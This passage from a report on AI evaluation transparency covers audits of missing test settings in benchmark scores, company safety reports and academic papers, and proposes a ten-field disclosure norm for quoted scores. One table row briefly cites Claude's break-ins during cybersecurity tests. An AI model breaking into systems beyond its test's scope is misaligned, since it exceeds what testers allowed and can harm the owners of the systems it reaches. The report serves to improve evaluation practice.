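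Developers' own entries contained the fewest basic settings. Both the developer and an outside tester had reported a result for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For those pairs, the outside testers' entries contained 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%.

A blank can mean that the tester never published the setting, or only that the collection didn't pick it up. Some results came from software that reads the logs of testing programs, but others came from leaderboards, where a program may copy the score and miss a token limit stated in a footnote. Anthropic's system card, for example, gives the reasoning effort and tools behind many of its scores, so the 0.0% can't mean that developers publish nothing about their set-ups. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources.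 They may be right, but their argument doesn't distinguish settings the original documents omit from settings lost during collection. Checking a random sample of blank entries against the original documents would help separate the two.

Their median benchmark had entries in only 10.7% of the 28 documentation fields, but the collection method clearly affects this figure. The software that drafts benchmark summaries had covered 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among GPT-5's benchmarks, the large gap in documentation between those with and without a summary suggests that the median mostly describes benchmarks the software hadn't reached. The EvalEval Coalition reports that 78% of scores in a larger collection had an undisclosed set-up item. This isn't evidence that disclosure has improved, because both the collection and the list of settings may have changed.

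Blank fields have less effect on the finding about who reports results. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can seldom check one party's score against another's. Developer-only results were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). A second tester would be especially useful for agent benchmarks because their scores depend on more settings than most.

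When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). These groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the collection, and some differences may come from chance or legitimate differences in set-up, so the result does not show that half of all published scores would fail a second test.

### Safety tests in company reports

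Reed and colleagues looked more closely at the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each chemical or biological benchmark test against STREAM. Two analysts usually scored each test independently, the group settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the results became final.

For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight, at least one met it in full. Reporting on individual tests met far fewer criteria. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

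The companies also omitted different information. On the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human comparison but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results on six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Readers couldn't have known this from Google's report. The virology comparison unfairly favors Gemini, though, because the experts took the harder format.

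No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: an example question, a full account of the elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

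These reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might score some criteria differently. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so a typical report from that spring would probably have scored lower. No one seems to have repeated the comparison on later reports. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but that is weaker evidence than a second count.

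### Papers that introduce benchmarks

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which figure to cite. They then scored the papers and code repositories behind eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of five kinds of information:

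| Information | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, items and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers got full marks for the scaffold and environment, because none gave a digest, a code that identifies the exact software image in which the tests ran. Some instead gave a tag, a name that the maintainers can later reassign to different software.

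The scaffold field raises the agent papers' average, which would fall to 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers it. The cost field has a larger effect. Leaving it out raises the agent papers' average to 0.47 and the other papers' to 0.71, so agent papers still score lower.

One person did the scoring in a single pass, and the results look uneven in places. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used in training, but SWE-bench got zero even though its paper also reports training time. The sample is also small and consists of papers that introduced benchmarks. The SWE-bench paper's score of 0.20 therefore applies to the original tests, which were run before most modern scaffolds existed. Companies that now quote SWE-bench scores may disclose much more or less.

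### Academic tests of existing models

*Frontier Lag* covers far more papers in less depth. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract details from the abstracts of 18,574 papers, published mostly between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested existing models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. They could also get the full text of about a quarter of them. Where a detail applied, this is how often the papers stated it:

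| Detail | Abstract | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | About 22% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning on or off | 2.2% | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | About 3% | 18.4% |

An abstract has little room for settings, so the second column is the fairer measure. Even there, only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) stated every setting that applied to their model. The share was 0.6% for papers from 2023 and 3.0% for early 2026. Full texts were easier to obtain in medicine than in most fields, and 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of coding papers. The 18.4% may therefore be too high for the literature as a whole. An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues found a date in 50.9% of 159 medical papers in leading journals, so the journal probably matters too.

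Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, although the researchers tested particular models. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Two people labelled a sample of 231 papers to correct errors in the language model's labels. Using only one person's labels would have given an estimate of 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person, so the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate than "about half".

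### How such a paper can mislead

Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which researchers in 2026 test GPT-4o mini, a small and outdated model, on diagnosis, using a plain prompt and no tools or web search. Their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A clinician who reads both may decide not to try a current system that could help. The researchers reported their result accurately, but the clinician never learned the conditions under which it holds.

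The same thing can happen to a policymaker who reads that language models struggle with legal reasoning and concludes that rules on AI legal advice can wait. A favourable result can also mislead, as when a school reads that "AI shows promise in tutoring" and buys a cheaper product than the one the researchers tested.

A paper's methods section often doesn't make clear which model was tested. Without a test date, a name such as "ChatGPT" could refer to several models. To measure how far the tested models trailed the best available, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication when a paper gave no date. Under that assumption, the model tested in the typical paper was 10.45 points behind the best on Epoch AI's capability index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score,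 the gap was 3.52 points.

The audit doesn't show that any paper's conclusion was wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests on newer models or trace any claim from an abstract to a doctor or a government. They predicted that papers with negative conclusions would have tested models further behind the best, but they found no clear difference. The use of older models may therefore make the literature out of date without making it systematically too pessimistic.

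### Where the audits agree

All four audits found that readers often can't learn how much effort went into a result or what software the model worked with. These are among the conditions that can change a score most. Nearly all of the Evaluation Cards records omitted token limits. No company report described its elicitation in full, and no agent benchmark paper gave the cost of its runs. *Frontier Lag* found that only 5.6% of the full texts reporting tests of a model capable of using tools stated whether the model had access to any.

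Papers often omit statistical information as well. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) sampled 320 papers and examined those that used a language model as the grader to compare systems. Among the papers to which the question applied, about 20% reported replication and 46% reported some measure of uncertainty.

The percentages can't be averaged, because they count different things:

| Audit | What it counts | Who or what checked it |
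|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | Software |
| STREAM comparison | Criteria met by each safety test | Usually two analysts |
| Twelve-paper audit | Points for each benchmark's paper and code | One person |
| *Frontier Lag* | Academic papers | A language model |

A document can also do well in one audit and badly in another. Suppose a paper states that an open model had one try per question, at temperature 0 and with reasoning on, but omits the token limit and the date. Evaluation Cards would flag it for a missing setting. In *Frontier Lag*, it would count as disclosing the reasoning mode but not the date. Moghadasi and Ghaderi might give it full marks for its model and sampling settings, as they did for a paper on the AgentBench benchmark, although that paper left out similar details.

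### The Transparency Index

None of the four audits shows whether companies are becoming more open. The best-known attempt to track this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report a sharp fall after an earlier rise:

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score |
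|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from all the companies | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, public documents for 6 | 40.7 |

The rise came partly from asking companies for reports, in which they could publish new information. Scores then fell when the questions changed. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were completely new, and Wan and colleagues made some of the others stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also warns readers about the change in criteria. All six companies whose year-on-year changes Wan and colleagues list scored lower in 2025, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, but the new questions affect these comparisons too. The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing something specific. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published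 the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

The index also provides little information about test conditions, because most of its questions are about other matters, such as training data, computing and usage. Only three are about whether a company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its evaluations. Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish evaluation results but often gave too little detail to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

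### Why details go missing

Cost may be one reason for incomplete reporting. Running a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi speculate that researchers leave out the cost because it makes their results look expensive. Cost may well explain why academics test older models or only part of a benchmark, but they could report the model version and reasoning setting in about two sentences.

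Deadlines are a more plausible reason that company reports give so little detail. Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release, and one company told the Transparency Index team that its staff were too busy to prepare a report. Still, someone could copy the number of questions or the published human score from a benchmark's paper in minutes.

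Competition and secrecy surely explain some omissions. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about what competitors would learn from their government forms. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers, though they have no direct evidence of the companies' motives. They are less persuaded that safety concerns prevent a developer from publishing even one example question, since OpenAI had already published test material with the sensitive parts removed. Secrecy can't explain every omission, because academics writing about public benchmarks leave out many of the same details.

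There is better evidence that people omit details because nobody asks for them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers, only omissions. When the Transparency Index team asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. In 2025, companies saw their first results and then clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures. Their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, although a few of the changes came from more consistent scoring.

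Companies can refuse to disclose information, and the number that submitted reports to the index fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which Stanford HAI takes as a sign that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide pressures. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers, which scored in the middle, want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, whose buyers may ask harder questions than consumers do. However, more than half of the responses in Kuehnert and colleagues' government forms gave no results, which suggests that such buyers can't be relied on to insist on them.

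## A minimum disclosure for every quoted score

If testers leave out conditions mainly because nobody asks for them, a short list of what to ask for could help. This report proposes that anyone who quotes an AI test score should give ten kinds of information with it, or link to a record that does. No journal, company or standards body has adopted this norm.

Existing lists are longer or have a different purpose. STREAM's 28 criteria suit a test for dangerous abilities but are too many to attach to a number in a headline. The most similar list is the schema that Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote for their audit. Its template for a single run has 34 entries under five headings, including the number of tool calls, but none for safeguards, margins of error or the tester's ties to the developer.

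### Which conditions belong

A condition belongs on the list if a plausible change in it could move the score by more than the difference a reader's decision turns on. Let $V_c$ be the plausible values of condition $c$, let $S(v)$ be the score when $c$ has the value $v$ and everything else stays the same, and let $d$ be the difference that matters to the reader. The condition belongs if

$$\max_{v,v'\in V_c}|S(v)-S(v')|>d$$

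The invented model Rowan solved 41% of its hacking tasks, and its developer's threshold for extra security was 35%, so $d$, the gap between the score and the threshold, is 6 points. Cutting the budget from 100 million tokens per task to 10 million lowered the score to 28%. That 13-point drop is larger than $d$, so the budget belongs in the disclosure.

Publishers don't know every reader's decision, so they can set $d$ to the smallest difference their own claim relies on, such as the distance to a danger threshold or the lead over the next model in a table. A company that claims first place by 1.7 points then has to disclose nearly everything, while one that claims only a rough level of ability can disclose less.

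Few testers have the resources to vary every condition, so most will have to rely on published measurements from similar tests. The table gives one such measurement for each field where measuring makes sense.

| Field | How far it has moved a result | Acceptable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | 38 points, Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond | Exact version, reasoning setting, active safeguards, and how the score treats refusals and fallback answers |
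| Scaffold and tools | 44 points, Fable 5.1 on Chartography | Name and version of the scaffold, the tools, and the internet access that testers confirmed |
| Elicitation and budget | 95 points, one class of tests in Meta's hacking benchmark | What the testers tried and on which items, the limits per task, and the gain from the last doubling |
| Attempt rule | 16 points, Grok 3 on AIME 2025 | Tries per item and how they became one mark |
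| Items and exclusions | 17 points, GPT-4o on SWE-bench and its Verified subset | Benchmark version, number of items used out of the total, and reasons for any gap; for patients or users, who they were and when the prediction came |
| Grader | 36 points, three rules for extracting the same answers | The program, model or people, the scoring rule, and the result of any check on the grades |
| Uncertainty | Not a condition | An interval, the number of runs, and whether the interval covers items, runs or both |
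| Tester, date and ties | 14 points, three organisations testing GPT-5 on MATH-500 | Who ran the test and when, and any payment, ownership or special access |
| Plans fixed in advance | From strong anchoring to its reverse, in versions of one experiment | The date and location of the plan, or "none", and how many variants the testers tried |
| Withheld details | Not a condition | What the publisher left out, why, and who has seen it, or "nothing" |

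The margin of error and the note on withheld details are on the list even though they fail the inclusion test, since neither changes how an evaluation runs. Readers need the margin of error to judge whether a difference in scores could be due to chance, and the note to know which entries outsiders can't check.

The test excludes two of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's headings, the money spent and the breakdown of failures, because they help readers understand a result but don't alter it. The token limit stays because it alters the result.

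Their scoring rules help decide what counts as an entry. "We evaluate on the test set" is too vague, whereas "500 problems from SWE-bench Verified" is enough. "Unknown" should also be acceptable, since a tester who has to fill every space may guess.

### One result at three lengths

Hardware testing has a precedent for short and long forms of disclosure. The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes a result to name the submitting organisation, the system, and the benchmark and its version in the main text, table or figure. The date, source and identifying number of the result go in a footnote. If MLCommons hasn't reviewed the result, the publisher must put "unverified" next to the score.

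For an AI score, the shortest form is one sentence. For Rowan it could be:

"Rowan solved 41 of 100 private hacking tasks in its developer's own test, with its filters off and one try of up to 100 million tokens at each task."

A writer with less room should keep the conditions that could change the score the most. For Rowan, the writer should keep the budget. For a chart-reading test, it would be more important to include the tools.

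A launch page has room for a row:

| System | Score (95% interval) | Items | Scaffold and tools | Limit per task | Tries | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan, final checkpoint, filters off | 41% (32–51%) | 100 of 100, private set, version 2 | In-house scaffold 3.1, command line, no internet | 100 million tokens | 1 | Developer, October 2026; unverified |

The row should link to the full record:

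| Field | Rowan's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Final checkpoint, identical to the released model; high reasoning effort; filters off; three refusals counted as failures |
| Scaffold and tools | In-house scaffold 3.1, with a digest of its software image; command line and code tools; no internet, confirmed by trying to reach outside addresses |
| Elicitation and budget | Twelve prompts and three scaffolds, tuned on 40 separate tasks; up to 100 million tokens and $100 per task; last doubling added 4 points |
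| Attempt rule | One try per task |
| Items and exclusions | All 100 tasks in version 2 of the private set; none excluded |
| Grader | Program that looks for a secret code on the target machine; staff read 20 successful runs and agreed with every mark |
| Uncertainty | 32–51%, from one run; covers the choice of tasks and randomness in the answers |
| Tester, date and ties | The developer's safety team, 5–9 October 2026; no outside tester |
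| Plans fixed in advance | Filed with a government institute on 28 September; 35 or more solved tasks trigger extra security; no deviations |
| Withheld details | Tasks and prompts, to prevent contamination and misuse; the institute has seen both |

The interval extends below 35%, so a developer that disliked the result could argue that Rowan's true ability might be under the threshold. The entry on the plan rules out this argument because it shows that the developer had agreed in advance to act on the number of tasks solved.

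### Comparison tables

A table of scores needs its own rules because the comparison can be unfair even when every score is accurate. MLCommons allows comparisons only between compatible versions of the same MLPerf benchmark. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a database-testing body, similarly bars any comparison between its official results and results from modified versions of its tests, and it requires the modified-test results to carry a disclaimer (TPC, 2019).

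A similar ban would empty most AI launch tables, because developers seldom test one another's models in a shared set-up. It seems better to allow these comparisons and make the differences visible:

- A borrowed score carries its source and date.
- If a condition differs between two scores in a row, the publisher names the difference beside them.
- The publisher marks a winner only if the lead exceeds the margin of error and no named difference could plausibly explain it.
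- A comparison with people states who they were and what time and resources they had.
- If a benchmark's creators have withdrawn it, the publisher mentions this next to the score.

The last rule comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, which runs tests of computer hardware. Anyone who publishes a result from its retired 2006 processor benchmark must plainly disclose the retirement. Companies could do the same for SWE-bench Verified.

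### Claims that a model can't do something

"Rowan can't break into this network" should become "Rowan failed in 20 tries with up to 100 million tokens each." The publisher should add whether the score was still rising as the token budget increased, and how many failures came from refusals, cut-off answers or broken tools. If the claim is about danger, the publisher should also name the kind of attacker it covers.

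The number of tries matters more here than readers may expect. If a model fails all $k$ independent tries, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/k}$$

For 20 tries, $p_{\max}$ is about 14%. If the true success rate is 5%, all 20 tries will fail about 36% of the time, but an attacker who makes 100 tries will almost certainly succeed at least once. A tester who sees no successes should therefore publish $p_{\max}$ as well as the zero.

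### The norm against the earlier cases

The second column names the subject of the section that covers each case in full.

| Case | Section | Entry or rule that would have helped | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's fallback answers | Model, safeguards and scaffold | Model and safeguards | Choosing the score that suits a given reader |
| Launch tables of September 2026 | Model, safeguards and scaffold | Comparison rules | No experiment that tested all four models together |
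| o3's results in 2024 and 2025 | Effort and computing | Model version, elicitation and budget | In December 2024, outsiders couldn't know how the released model would differ |
| Grok 3's chart | Attempts | Attempt rule for every score | No voting result for o3-mini-high |
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | Attempts | Model version, number of variants tried | Readers who missed Meta's "experimental" label |
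| Virology test in the o3 report | Questions and scoring | None, since OpenAI had stated the format | A format that may have hidden progress |
| SWE-bench Verified | Questions and scoring | Rule on withdrawn benchmarks, but only after February 2026 | Faulty tests and leaked tasks |
| Epic Sepsis Model | People and settings | Items, including the definition of sepsis and the timing | The size of the drop at another hospital |
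| GPT-4's bar exam percentile | People and settings | Rule on comparisons with people | Doubts about the essay grades |
| Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests | People and settings | Scaffold and tools, if someone had tested the connection | The break-ins, if nobody had |

The norm helps most when someone knew a condition that readers needed, as with Fable 5 and the Epic model, and least when the testers were unaware of the problem. For example, a complete record for a 2025 result on SWE-bench Verified would not have revealed the faulty tasks. The developers of Grok 3 and Llama 4 had published the main condition and people were still misled, which is an argument for putting conditions in the same sentence as the score.

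The audit trail that Ganhotra wants from every leaderboard would cover more of the SWE-bench problem, but the benchmark's maintainers would have to produce it, because a small team testing a model on a public benchmark can't screen 500 tasks for hidden requirements. The maintainers can do it once and let every tester link to the result.

Companies' private benchmarks need both kinds of record. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 launch announcement that the model scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how anyone had checked them. Under the norm, OpenAI could keep the questions private but would have to state how many there were, who graded the answers and how uncertain the 4.6-point gain was.

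### Would anyone fill it in properly?

Software can reduce the work for small teams. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agent programs save a record at the end of every run. They estimate that each result takes roughly zero extra effort once the software is in place. This estimate comes from two programs, and they describe the patches as short examples that aren't ready for production use. The converters and validation system in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) also spare a team from designing its own format. People would still have to write the entries on elicitation, ties, plans and withheld details, but for a routine test these might take four sentences.

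Box-ticking is a more serious worry, and a randomised trial from animal research bears on it. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE to normal handling or to a request for a completed reporting checklist. No paper in either group met the whole standard. Only one of its 38 items improved, with the share of papers giving details of how the animals were kept rising from 52.1% to 74.1%. The journal never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

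Reporting improved more where editors pushed harder for it. *Nature* and its sister journals made a checklist mandatory during revision in 2013. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) found that the number of their papers on live animals reporting all four key safeguards against bias rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 181. About five in six still omitted at least one safeguard, but similar papers in other journals hardly changed.

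A study of medical abstracts is more relevant to short formats. *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) followed five leading journals after the release of a reporting standard for abstracts. In the two journals that enforced the standard, mostly by emailing authors to ask for a revision, abstracts came to include an average of 5.41 of nine often-omitted items, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted. The other three journals showed no significant improvement, although one recommended the standard to its authors.

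Neither of these studies was randomised, so something else about the stricter journals may explain part of the gain. Abstracts in psychiatry also improved after the same standard appeared, from 38.4% to 45.4% of the possible score, and *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* found that the improvement didn't depend on whether a journal endorsed the standard. But endorsing a standard is a much weaker measure than sending papers back. The evidence suggests that a norm for AI scores would change little unless someone compared the entries with the test records. Hair and colleagues suggest concentrating on a few key items, which is a reason to ask for ten fields rather than 38.

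### Gaming, leaks and false assurance

Reiter (2025), in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, doubts that good design is enough to make a leaderboard useful. Disclosure doesn't remove the motive to cheat either. SPEC has long had rules on how companies may present its scores, yet it had to invalidate about 2,600 results because Intel's compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, used unfair optimisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. The norm would make some tricks harder, such as changing the number of tries without saying so, but a company could still train a model on questions that resemble the test. ISED warns that rigid formats can invite gaming, so the fields should also allow free text and change when testing methods do.

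The risk of leaking dangerous methods is easier to manage, because none of the ten fields requires the text of a prompt, a jailbreak or a test question. A developer that considers even a tool's name hazardous can list the name as withheld and show it to a government institute.

No one seems to have tested whether people make better decisions when AI scores come with conditions. Some readers will ignore the conditions, and a headline writer may quote only the "41%". Hopewell and colleagues point out that some health practitioners can read only the abstract of a study, which is a reason to include the most important conditions in even the shortest form, though it doesn't show that practitioners would act on them.

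A complete form can also make a bad test look sound. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* compared authors' submitted checklists with their papers and found contradictions, including important welfare details marked "not relevant", though it had only three checklists to examine. Automatic checks may also catch little. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's validation program, for example, would accept a temperature of 999.

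For this reason, the norm has no total score and no badge. Every record should be marked "unverified" until a named outsider has compared it with the logs, and the outsider should state which entries they compared.

### Who could enforce it

Leaderboards could start soonest, because their operators decide what appears beside a score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard accept a record with each submission, show which fields are complete, and group results that share a benchmark set-up and a scaffold. This requires no agreement between companies and no reruns. Operators could also compare a random sample of records with the logs, a step PLOS ONE left out.

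A benchmark's owner has more power over how scores are quoted if it controls the benchmark's name. MLCommons can require a company to take down a misleading MLPerf claim within three business days. It can also publicly correct the claim, bar the company from future submissions or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. The TPC can fine its members up to $10,000 per infraction or expel them. Many AI benchmarks are free to download and have no such terms, so their creators can do little about a launch page that misuses a score.

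MLCommons has extended this approach to AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to publish only official results, not practice results, and require them to state the language, version and system. This prevents a company from practising many times and advertising its best run, but it also stops outside researchers from publishing critical results of their own, which makes the rule too restrictive for most benchmarks.

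A journal editor can return a paper that omits the model version or the number of tries, and Hopewell and colleagues' results suggest that an email during revision may be enough to get these details added. But the launch pages that most buyers read never go through a journal.

Buyers can ask for the full record before they sign a contract and make payment depend on a test with their own data. A hospital group or a state government can probably insist on this, but a small firm choosing among three large developers has to take what they offer. The coalition of governments behind the vendor forms can already request the record through those forms, but it would have to stop accepting forms with no results.

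In some places, regulators can act against false or misleading claims without a new AI law. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software summarises patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to disclose for five years what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the figure, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). It could instead hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*.

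The settlement imposed no fine, and the company denied wrongdoing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The settlement binds one company and covers fewer conditions than the ten fields. Still, Texas reached it under ordinary consumer-protection law, and other attorneys general could seek similar terms from any company that advertises a score without explaining how it got that score.
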